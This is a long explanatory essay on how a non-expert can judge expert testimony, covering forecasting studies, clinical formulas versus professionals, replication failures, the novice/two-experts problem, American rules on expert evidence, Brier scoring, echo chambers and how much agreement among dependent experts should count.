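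The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a review for Econlib (2005) that Tetlock's results show experts are overconfident about controversial matters, which is what he asked them about, but don't show that they are overconfident about their field's core findings. An economist's prediction of next year's growth deserves little weight, but her statement that printing money very fast causes inflation deserves much more.

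### Professionals against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also report a review from 2000 of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies and the professional in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. The formulas had some of their biggest advantages in predicting college grades, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

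An experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps explain this. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated their decisions, and he tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no extra knowledge, but unlike the clinicians, it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

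Kahneman and Klein point out that most of these studies involved weak and noisy signs, where the formulas were often wrong too, so the results don't show that the clinicians were incompetent. Formulas also depend on people to choose what to measure, collect similar cases and notice when conditions have changed. Given these results, a novice can usefully ask a professional whether there is a tested rule for the decision and whether the professional uses it.

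### Medical reversals and failed replications

Doctors get good feedback about many things, but they can easily misjudge whether a treatment works. Many patients recover anyway, so a doctor who prescribes something useless will still see people get better. In vertebroplasty, for example, doctors inject cement into a broken vertebra to relieve pain. Patients reported relief, and the procedure became popular. In 2009, two trials compared it with a sham procedure, and patients who had the sham improved about as much.

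In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 articles (40%), supported it in 138 (38%) and were inconclusive in the other 79.

The 40% figure shows that "doctors have done this for years" is much weaker evidence than a good trial. It doesn't show that 40% of medicine is wrong, because it covers only practices that somebody thought worth testing and whose results one leading journal published. It leaves out practices that nobody would test, such as closing a severed artery.

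Replication projects measure whether a single published result appears again when other researchers repeat the study. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on its repeats of 100 psychology studies. The effect was statistically significant in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated laboratory experiments in biomedicine and reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of the repeats succeeded, depending on the definition of success. The SCORE project reported in 2026 that it had repeated findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half were replicated.

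A failed replication does not mean that a field's consensus was wrong. The original result may have been a fluke, but the repeat may also have missed a real effect, or the two studies may have differed in some way that mattered. A consensus normally rests on many studies of different kinds. Replication rates are a good reason to give little weight to one surprising new finding, even if an eminent scientist announces it.

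### Mizrahi's argument that expert opinion is weak evidence

Mizrahi, whose view Walton rejects, draws a much more general conclusion from evidence of this sort. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, reasons as follows:

1. An argument from expert opinion is weak unless an expert's saying that p makes p significantly more likely to be true.
2. Studies of experts show that it doesn't.
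3. So arguments from expert opinion are weak.

Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that gives the right time 55% of the time. As Walton objected, Mizrahi considers only an expert's unsupported word. He deliberately sets aside cases where most experts agree or where the listener can appeal to the expert's evidence.

Mizrahi supports the second premise with Tetlock's study and several other findings. Clinical psychologists got no better results from therapy than non-experts did. Tax returns contained more errors when professionals prepared them. Senior doctors were no better than interns at predicting what end-of-life care elderly patients would want. About one in 12 diagnoses was wrong in a way that could seriously harm the patient, and about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals were rejected within a few years.

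Of these, only Tetlock's study compared experts with chance. A doctor who makes a dangerous mistake in one diagnosis out of 12 avoids one about 92% of the time. The figure for medical journals is about new findings, which are a small part of what doctors know. The other results compare experts with non-experts, and Botting (2018) points out in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know* that both groups could be right most of the time.

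Mizrahi answers in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (2019) that novices know nothing about the subject and so must be guessing, which gives them an even chance of being right. This is a mistake, because novices can know something about a subject. People who fill in their own tax returns, for example, aren't merely guessing. Even a pure guess has an even chance of being right only if there are two possible answers, and Tetlock's questions had three. A watch can show 720 different times, so one that was right to the minute 55% of the time would be a bad watch, but it would still be right hundreds of times more often than a guess.

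Botting mainly objects to the first premise. He thinks a listener should never believe something more firmly than the expert who said it, a rule he calls "doubt-preservation". Economists making forecasts and doctors making difficult diagnoses usually know they may be wrong. Their word may be a very good reason to hold the same tentative opinion, though not to be certain of it. Botting says even the 55% watch would justify accepting a bet at even odds.

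Mizrahi replies that Botting has confused how strongly someone believes a conclusion with how well the premises support it. An expert's testimony is supposed to be evidence that a claim is true, not merely that the expert suspects it. Mizrahi grants that the word of someone who had usually been right would be strong evidence, but says the research gives no reason to think experts have usually been right.

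Botting is right that an expert doesn't make a claim more probable by sounding unsure about it. But an expert can also report a probability. "There is a 30% chance of rain" is good testimony if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecaster says so, and Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best professional groups at this. Botting's rule doesn't help someone who listens to a hedgehog, though, because hedgehogs too often call things certain or impossible.

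Another critic, Seidel, objects that Mizrahi learned all this from experts on expertise, so his argument undermines itself. Mizrahi answers that he trusts those researchers only to have followed proper procedures, not to have good judgment. Botting finds this unconvincing because the experts who turned out to be wrong had often followed proper procedures too.

Mizrahi's distinction is reasonable, but it greatly limits what his argument can show, because much of what scientists tell the public also comes from procedures such as trials, measurements and counts. Mizrahi mentions that emergency staff at Cook County Hospital in Chicago got much better at recognising which patients with chest pain were not having heart attacks once they followed a set procedure. But a patient there still has to trust whoever reports the result.

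The remaining argument gives good reason not to trust the unaided judgment of experts on questions that nobody has been able to test, especially forecasts about politics, markets and individual lives. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, similarly accepts that the evidence shows expert predictions to be unreliable but denies that it discredits expert opinion in general.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

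Other questions are beyond experts because they depend on value judgments. An epidemiologist who has estimated how many infections closing the schools would prevent has no special authority to say whether preventing them is worth the lost schooling. Worsnip gives two similar examples. An economist may know which policy would maximise national income without knowing whether income matters more than equality, and a climate scientist is not an authority on what people owe to future generations.

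Value judgments are easy to miss when they are expressed in words that sound factual. A scientist who says a beach is safe has estimated the risk of swimming there and also judged that risk acceptable. A swimmer can accept her estimate and still disagree that the beach is safe enough for a small child.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are experts on morality itself. Worsnip lists Julia Driver, Sarah McGrath and Alison Hills among those who think people generally should not defer to others on purely moral questions. Paulina Sliwa, David Enoch and Eric Wiland think such deference can be permissible or even required.

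Both sides have to explain why moral deference seems odd. In *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance*, Palmira gives the example of Samuel, who believes that Saguenay is in Quebec only because Christine told him. Nobody minds that. It would seem stranger if Samuel knew all the same facts as Christine but believed that breaking a promise was wrong only because she said so. One explanation is that there are no objective moral facts to be an expert on. Palmira is mainly concerned with judgments about knowledge and rationality, and offers a different explanation for those. If two people know the same facts and think equally clearly, the supposed expert is in no better position to judge.

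Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of a set of moral dilemmas changed moral philosophers' answers, as it did other people's. The order mattered even when the philosophers knew the dilemmas well. Philosophers could still be better judges than most people, but this would be hard to find out, because no later event shows that a philosopher's answer was wrong. Their arguments may be more useful than their verdicts, since other people can assess the arguments for themselves.

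### Experts who speak outside their field

Nathan Ballantyne calls treating oneself as an expert outside one's field "epistemic trespassing". Worsnip applies the term to scientists who claim special authority about values, and warns that they risk making the public resent experts.

Experts also make claims about factual questions outside their own fields. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and other scientists failed to reproduce it. Whether fusion had occurred was a question for nuclear physicists, though Mizrahi uses the case to illustrate how expert opinion can fail. His other illustration is an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs American businesses $200 billion to $250 billion a year. The bureau had no record of any data or method behind the figure. The FBI is expert at investigating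 crimes, but estimating their cost to the economy is a job for economists.

Kahneman and Klein's work suggests why experts answer questions outside their competence. Professionals get plenty of feedback on their usual tasks, which makes them confident, and they carry that confidence over to tasks on which they get almost no feedback. Weather forecasters and engineers seem less prone to this and tend to refuse such questions. An expert who sometimes says "that isn't my field" is probably more reliable when she does answer.

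It matters less that experts are judging questions outside their field when nobody has much skill at answering those questions. The specialists Tetlock studied struggled to predict a country's future better than people from other fields did, because knowing more about the country didn't help them much.

### Sorting a question into parts

Most of the questions that people take to experts are mixtures. Suppose a woman wants to know whether to move her pension into a particular investment fund. She could sort the question as follows:

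1. Split it into smaller questions. What does the fund charge? What tax would she owe? How far have similar funds fallen in bad years? Will this one beat the market? How much risk is worth taking for a bigger pension?
2. Take out the questions of value. How much risk is worth taking depends on what she wants from her retirement, so an adviser can describe the choices but has no special authority to make them.
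3. For each question of fact, ask whether people in the field soon find out when they are wrong, or whether someone has tested the answer in a way that could have shown it to be false. The questions about charges, tax and past losses pass. Whether this fund will beat the market does not.
4. Match each question that passes to the right kind of expert. An accountant may know more about the tax than the person selling the fund.
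5. For a question that fails, look at the record of similar cases. Nobody can tell her whether this fund will beat the market, but she can find out how many funds like it have done so.

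## Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose a woman finds a crack in the wall of her house and pays two surveyors to look at it. One tells her that the foundations are sinking and need £30,000 of work. The other says that the house settled decades ago and that she can fill the crack and paint over it. Surveyors can answer this sort of question, but she isn't one, and she can't believe them both.

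Goldman calls this the novice/2-experts problem. Plato had raised a version of it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Another doctor could compare the suspect's answers with her own, but a novice has no answers that she trusts. Goldman compares her to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. A novice might look for similar evidence about experts, and Goldman lists five sources of it:

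- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts, which counts for less if they have copied each other
- ratings of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases, which can distort even sincere testimony
- the experts' track records

### What a novice can learn from arguments

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice can't judge its truth from her own knowledge, and *exoteric* if she can. A surveyor's statement that the clay under the house has shrunk is esoteric. "The crack is wider at the top than at the bottom" is exoteric, because the owner can check it with a ruler.

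An argument gives a listener *direct* justification if she has good reason to accept its premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Novices rarely get this from experts, because they can't check most of the premises and it takes expertise to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But a novice can get *indirect* justification by treating the way an expert argues as evidence of how much she knows. In Goldman's example, one expert has an answer to every piece of evidence her rival offers, while the rival never answers hers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but a likely explanation for the difference is that the first expert knows more.

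Suppose the surveyor who wants to repair the foundations points out that a door has begun to stick, and his rival replies that damp weather swells wooden doors. The rival then shows him old paint inside the crack, which suggests the crack has been there for years, and he changes the subject. The owner has learned something from his failure to respond, even if she can't be sure what old paint proves. She should still write and ask him about the paint, because he may only have been in a hurry.

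Fluency is much poorer evidence. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth answers may come from long familiarity with the subject, but they may also come from debating practice or a lawyer's coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are good debaters too. If someone is paid to have a reply ready for everything, their replies have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the fact that they have one is almost no evidence either way.

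A novice may find an expert's exoteric statements, the ones a novice can check, more useful than the impressive ones. If a surveyor reports that the crack is wider at the top and the owner measures it and finds that it isn't, the owner can tell that the surveyor was careless without knowing anything about soil.

### What credentials certify

A degree or licence is a form of agreement among experts. Goldman assumes that examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is therefore good evidence that its holder can apply the field's methods, but it is not evidence that those methods work.

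Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, a phrenologist who claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert, because nobody can do this competently. If a college of phrenology had set strict examinations, the best marks would have gone to the students who had learned the most errors. A novice who doubted one of its diplomas could have asked other phrenologists, but they would have learned the same errors and vouched for the diploma.

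A novice needs evidence from outside the field to get out of this circle. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, says that he can barely understand aeronautical engineers, but he can see that planes rarely fall down. That gives him a reason to trust the field as a whole, and therefore the licences it grants. The same reasoning can support trust in fields that produce nothing an outsider can judge. Few people can assess a claim in particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can tell that nuclear reactors work.

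Even in a sound field, credentials are better for ruling people out than for choosing between those who remain. If both surveyors hold the same qualification, it favours neither. Levy describes a finer ranking proposed by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, which rises from people with a first degree, through those with a master's and a doctorate, to active researchers and finally winners of major grants and awards. Levy replies that in long-running disputes both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences before he helped to cast doubt on climate science. He was known for his work in solid-state physics, so Walton's question about the expert's field would have reduced the weight of his opinion. But Levy points out that climate science also draws on physics, and a novice may not know which kinds of physicist are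 qualified to judge it.

### How American courts screen experts

Judges are novices in most of the science that comes before them, but they must decide which experts a jury may hear. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) traces how American federal courts have done this. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court kept out lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Many other courts adopted this test. It let a judge rely on the relevant field's opinion, but it could exclude a sound new method and admit an unsound one that all its practitioners accepted.

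The Supreme Court changed the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects. It held that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's methods are reliable, and suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
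- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards controlling its use
- how far the scientific community accepts it

Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". The families' experts failed the new test as well. An appeals court complained in 1995 that it had only their qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances that they were reliable. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. It also remarked that general acceptance within a discipline does not help show that testimony is reliable if the discipline itself is unreliable, as astrology is.

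The present rule is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took its current form in December 2023. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the witness must also show that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or settle a fact
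- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule because many judges had been leaving questions of reliability to juries. It also reworded part (d) to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. In its notes, the committee warns forensic experts in particular not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective.

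Rule 702 keeps out some bad experts, but a judge may still admit two who contradict each other because, according to the notes, testimony can be reliable enough to admit without being correct. The jury then has to decide which expert to believe, which is Goldman's problem. A novice outside court can still ask about error rates. The owner of the house could ask each surveyor how often cracks like hers turn out to be harmless, and how they know.

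### Claims that become checkable later

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Despite Worsnip's dilemma, she can check some of an expert's past answers, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check at another. Goldman imagines someone in 2000 saying that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone outside in Santa Fe on that day will know. If one person's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can conclude that she has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they never learn what it is.

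Repairs work the same way. A driver may not know what is wrong with her car, but she can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Goldman adds that many such problems have a huge number of possible solutions, so a guess is unlikely to be right. A doctor choosing a treatment, for example, has tens of thousands of medicines to pick from.

A visible result may not show whether everything the expert said was true. Levy points out that a driver can tell that her new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out, she would have to compare many drivers and many mechanics. Experts may also disagree about what happened. Researchers still dispute whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered death rates, although deaths are among the easiest things to count.

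The owner of the cracked house can do better, because her surveyors make different predictions that she can test. If the foundations are still sinking, the crack should keep growing. If it is safe to wait, she can fix a cheap gauge across the crack and read it every month for a year.

Goldman concedes that novices seldom know the track records of the two experts they are comparing. A juror, for example, can't investigate the witnesses. But a few proven experts can vouch for many others, because people who learn their methods from them are probably competent too.

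### Scoring a forecaster

Many experts give probabilities, and these are harder to mark as right or wrong. If a forecaster says that there is an 80% chance of rain and it stays dry, she may still have been right about the chance. The usual solution is to score many forecasts together with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each event, take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the differences and average them:

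$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast for event $i$, $o_i$ is its outcome and $N$ is the number of events. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. (Some forecasting tournaments use a version that is twice as large.)

Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, of which eight happen:

| Forecast for every event | Total for the eight that happened | Total for the two that didn't | Brier score |
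|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 | 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 | 0.16 |
| **100%** | 8 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.20 |
| **50%** | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 |

The people who said 80% and 100% both expected each event to happen, so a simple count would give them the same record of eight out of ten. The Brier score is worse for the one who claimed to be certain. It also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% gets the best score, on average, by saying 80%. Someone who could tell which events were more likely to happen would do far better than any of the three. Forecasts of 95% for the eight that happened and 10% for the two that didn't would score 0.004.

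Because easy questions flatter everyone, scores are comparable only when people have forecast the same events.

### How long a record needs to be

A short record can easily come from luck. Someone who is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions will get at least 8 out of 10 right about 17% of the time. The same person will almost never get at least 40 out of 50, although that is also 80%:

| | At least 8 of 10 | At least 40 of 50 |
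|---|---|---|
| **Chance for someone right 60% of the time** | 17% | 0.2% |
| **Chance for someone right 80% of the time** | 68% | 58% |
| **Likelihood ratio** | about 4 | about 265 |

The likelihood ratio in the last row measures how strongly the record favours the better forecaster. If a novice starts out thinking that an expert is equally likely to be the better or the worse forecaster, the short record leaves about a one in five chance that the expert is the worse one. The long record makes that very unlikely.

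The short record is even weaker evidence if the novice heard about the forecaster because of it. In a group of 20 people who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets 8 or more out of 10. If a television producer then invites that person on air, the viewers won't hear about the other 19. These figures also assume that the questions are independent, and fifty predictions that all depend on whether there is a recession are closer to one prediction than to fifty.

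### Fields that outsiders cannot test

In some fields, outsiders have no test for expertise, such as checking whether a predicted eclipse occurs. Nguyen calls such a field a "cognitive island" if it also isn't linked to another field that has a test. He thinks morality and art are likely examples. Someone with no ear for free jazz can't tell a brilliant performance from a bad one, and critics' mistakes don't cause visible failures, as an engineer's might when a bridge collapses. People with different moral views will also choose different moral experts, so they can't settle their disagreement by agreeing on a licence for moral experts.

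According to Nguyen, the philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks the problem is much more widespread. In his view, only members of an academic discipline can apply its standards. A university dean can't judge job candidates outside their own field and has to rely on the department. Even the department often just counts a candidate's peer-reviewed papers, which leaves the judgment to specialists elsewhere. Millgram partly blames the 2008 mortgage crash on how hard it was for outsiders to check high-end finance.

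The dean's difficulty shows that outsiders can't easily rank individual specialists, but they may still be able to test the field. A dean who can't assess an aeronautical engineer's papers can still see that planes fly. Finance is a more worrying example, because outsiders could understand the crash when it came, but by then they had lost their money.

Experts can still be useful on a cognitive island, because few people there are complete novices. Nguyen imagines an academic adviser who keeps raising arguments he hadn't considered and which, on reflection, he finds better than his own. This gives him good reason to think she is the better judge. But this works only for someone whose judgment is already fairly good. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who chooses a moral adviser this way will probably choose a bad one, who will make his views worse.

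### Whether novices should give up

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem. A novice would need expertise to tell a good rebuttal from a plausible one, or a fair record from a doctored one. If she judges these things anyway, she is like an epistemic trespasser who pronounces on someone else's field, but with less training. Levy accepts that people use tests like Goldman's, but says they use them to extend trust they already have. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* all consider experts' credentials. They differ in which institutions they trust to vouch for an expert, and no list of tests will correct that.

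Research in psychology gives this some support. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people judge what others tell them. People already consider a source's past performance, its incentives and whether the majority agrees, so advising them to may not add much. They also check whether a message fits what they already believe, which protects their false beliefs along with the true ones.

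But Levy's argument works best for public disputes that have lasted for years, often because somebody has paid to keep them going. He acknowledges that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it already and the dispute has ended. The remaining disputes are therefore those where the tests work worst, which makes the tests look less useful than they are. Most people choosing a surveyor or a mechanic don't face an organised campaign to deceive them.

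A novice can make the simplest checks without judging matters outside her competence. Seeing an eclipse takes no expertise in astronomy, and reading a gauge on a wall takes no knowledge of foundations. Trust that starts from such results doesn't depend on already trusting the right institutions, and she can then use credentials to extend it to people whose work she can't check. If there are no such results and both experts are well qualified, she may have no good reason to prefer either. Remaining undecided is then more sensible than picking the better speaker.

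Levy would rather improve the signals people rely on. When buyers could no longer know every seller personally, trade associations and government rules helped guarantee the quality of goods. He wants something similar for information. This could help more people than any advice to novices, but it would take years and could give a dangerous amount of power to whoever ran it.

### Sources that teach distrust of everyone else

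All these tests can fail for someone who has learned to reject outside evidence before seeing it. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear from the other side, and hearing from it may be enough to change their minds. In an *echo chamber*, people may hear from the other side every day, but they have learned to think of everyone outside the group as dishonest or corrupt. Studies showing that conservatives and liberals visit many of the same news sites are therefore evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

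Leaders of an echo chamber often tell their followers in advance what outsiders will say. When scientists later deny the group's claims, the followers aren't troubled because they expected it. They may even trust the leader more for having predicted it. This is a mistake, because scientists would also deny the claims if the claims were false, so the successful prediction is almost no evidence that the leader is right.

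In 2016 an armed man entered a pizza restaurant in Washington to investigate an online conspiracy theory that it held child slaves. He found none and surrendered to the police. According to Nguyen, members of the forum where the theory had spread decided that he was a paid actor and treated his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

Warning people about other sources is sometimes justified. Medical schools warn their students about quacks, and Nguyen notes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of what he heard. A source should raise concern when it dismisses people simply because they are outsiders, whatever their evidence or past accuracy. A listener can ask such a source for a prediction that its critics would expect to fail. "They will attack us for saying this" doesn't count, since the critics would predict that too.

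## How much agreement among experts should count

People in an echo chamber hear the same claim from dozens of people they trust, which can feel like proof. Agreement among real experts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her house and consults ten surveyors, who all tell her that the foundations are sound. She has ten independent opinions if each surveyor visited and measured the crack, but she may have little more than one if nine of them only read the first surveyor's report.

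### When a second expert adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is therefore as accurate as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person doesn't make it more likely to be true if all four got it from the same source.

Bayes' rule gives the general condition. Let A stand for the first expert saying that p, and B for the second expert saying so too. The likelihood ratio for hearing both is a product of two fractions:

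$$\frac{P(A, B \mid p)}{P(A, B \mid \text{not-}p)} = \frac{P(A \mid p)}{P(A \mid \text{not-}p)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, p)}{P(B \mid A, \text{not-}p)}$$

The fraction with only A in it measures how strongly the first expert's opinion alone supports p. The last fraction compares how often the second expert agrees with the first when p is true and when p is false. If she agrees equally often in both cases, that fraction is 1 and her opinion doesn't change the probability of p. Goldman concludes that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

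Suppose that each of two experts says "yes" to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 4, and that the claim starts with a probability of 20%. If both say "yes", the result depends on how the second expert reached her opinion:

| The second expert | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Joint likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
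| **Copies the first** | 100% | 100% | 4 | 50% |
| **Mostly follows the first** | 95% | 70% | about 5.4 | 58% |
| **Is conditionally independent** | 80% | 20% | 16 | 80% |

Conditional independence means that once you know whether a claim is true, one expert's opinion does not help you predict the other's. Independent experts still agree often because they are both usually right. If half the claims they judge are true, these two will agree about 68% of the time.

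Even an expert who sometimes disagrees with another can add no evidence beyond the other's opinion. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who copies his neighbour's exam answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. If the neighbour is good at logic, the student will usually be right too. But someone who has already seen the neighbour's answer learns from the student's only whether he rolled a six.

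The side with more people can therefore be less likely to be right. Suppose a leader and ten people who copy him say "yes", while three experts who worked separately say "no", and each person's answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. The ten copiers add nothing to the leader's answer, so the "yes" side contributes a ratio of 4, while the "no" side contributes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. Someone who started at even odds should now put the odds that the three are right at 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who he thinks would not become more believable by outnumbering evolutionary biologists, because they depend more heavily on a few opinion leaders.

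An expert can be at least partly independent of her colleagues in two ways. She can reach her view by a separate route, like a second eyewitness or someone running a second experiment. Or she can check a colleague's reasons for faults and agree only after finding none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have so often learned from the same person. His caution seems right for a field the novice knows nothing about, though Goldman allows that scientists who regularly criticise each other deserve some presumption of independence.

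### Whether followers add anything

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate Coady's objection with the example of people who repeat a weather forecast. These people may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists, and if so, their trust is some evidence that the forecaster deserves it.

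A simple case illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, or bad, meaning that he guesses. For the novice, the forecaster's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Suppose also that a neighbour who knows something about forecasters would repeat a good one's forecast 90% of the time and a bad one's 30% of the time. If she repeats this forecast, the ratio rises to 4. If ten such neighbours judge the forecaster separately and all repeat his forecast, it rises to almost 9. More neighbours could not raise it above 9, because that is the ratio for a forecaster known to be good.

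So Coady is right about these neighbours, but they meet Goldman's condition. They are more likely to agree with a correct forecast than a false one, because correct forecasts come more often from good forecasters. Their agreement can show that the forecaster is worth listening to, but it can't correct the mistakes that good forecasters make. Coady also sees some truth in Goldman's principle, and his example is what economists call *information cascades*. These happen when people decide in turn and can see what earlier people chose. Once the first few have agreed, the rest may follow them and ignore their own information, so that a hundred matching choices contain only as much information as three or four.

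Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that Goldman's principle has no work to do. As Barnett reports her argument, it depends on whether the person who copied an answer used any judgment:

1. If he checked the answer, or checked that its author was reliable, his agreement adds some support even though his belief rests entirely on hers.
2. If he copied blindly, he was being irrational, so he was never her equal as a judge and his opinion deserves no weight for that reason alone.
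3. Either way, nobody needs a special rule that dependent opinions don't count.

Barnett accepts much of this but thinks the rule is still needed. Suppose the student has a 50% chance of catching a mistake in the answer he copies and never changes a correct one. He is then twice as likely to agree with a correct answer as with a wrong one. If he reads the answer through but never changes anything, his agreement is no evidence that the answer is correct, however careful he looks.

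In Barnett's strongest case, nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people can tell a chick's sex from the way it walks, and one person, Dawn, can tell from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chick is female and the millions say that it is male, the odds are even. Everyone is rational and equally reliable, so Lackey's explanation doesn't apply. The millions count as one opinion because anybody could have predicted that they would agree, whatever the chick's sex.

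Lackey is right that experts rarely copy one another blindly. Worsnip relies on her point when he says that a growing consensus normally strengthens the case for deference. But the extra support may be small. The expert in the table who mostly followed her colleague did some checking of her own, but her agreement raised the ratio only from 4 to 5.4.

### The jury theorem and its limit

The usual mathematical argument for trusting large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question in which each member has the same chance, above one half, of being right and the votes are conditionally independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3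 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

A shared source of error limits the gain from adding voters. Suppose that on one question in ten, all 101 voters get the answer wrong because they have read the same misleading report. On the other nine, they judge independently and each is right two-thirds of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 90% of the time, and a million voters would do no better.

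Shared sources of error limit how much agreement among experts should count. If ten independent experts each have a likelihood ratio of 4 and all say "yes", their joint ratio is more than a million. But suppose they all used the same blood samples, and if the claim is false, there is a 5% chance that contamination would make them all say "yes". Their joint ratio then can't be higher than 100% divided by 5%, or 20. An eleventh expert who used the same samples would barely help, but one with fresh samples could help a lot.

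### What makes a consensus worth trusting

A consensus is the agreement of nearly all qualified people in a field on a stated claim. Elizabeth Anderson, whose ranking of experts Levy criticised, believes that anyone with an ordinary education and internet access can find out whether a scientific consensus exists and whether to trust it. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute, sets out her criteria. Besides checking scientists' qualifications, lay people should ask:

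- **Are they honest?** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, misleading statistics and quotations taken out of context.
- **Do they respond to evidence?** It is a bad sign if they avoid peer review, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it.
- **Do the experts agree?** Statements by scientific academies, surveys of scientists and reviews of published research can show this. If they don't agree, Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment.

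Anderson illustrates the second question, about responding to evidence, with someone who says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first person just repeats the claim. A listener can notice this without knowing any biology. Worsnip objects that Anderson's criteria depend largely on status, so they won't persuade people who think that scientific institutions are biased. The question about responding to evidence is less open to that objection than the others. But real experts sometimes refuse to debate creationists, so silence alone is weak evidence that someone should not be trusted.

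Anderson's criteria can establish that experts agree, but not why. Time also reports three tests by the philosopher Boaz Miller that help determine the reason. A consensus is more likely to reflect knowledge if everyone involved accepts the same standards of evidence, if it rests on several lines of evidence, and if the people who share it are socially diverse.

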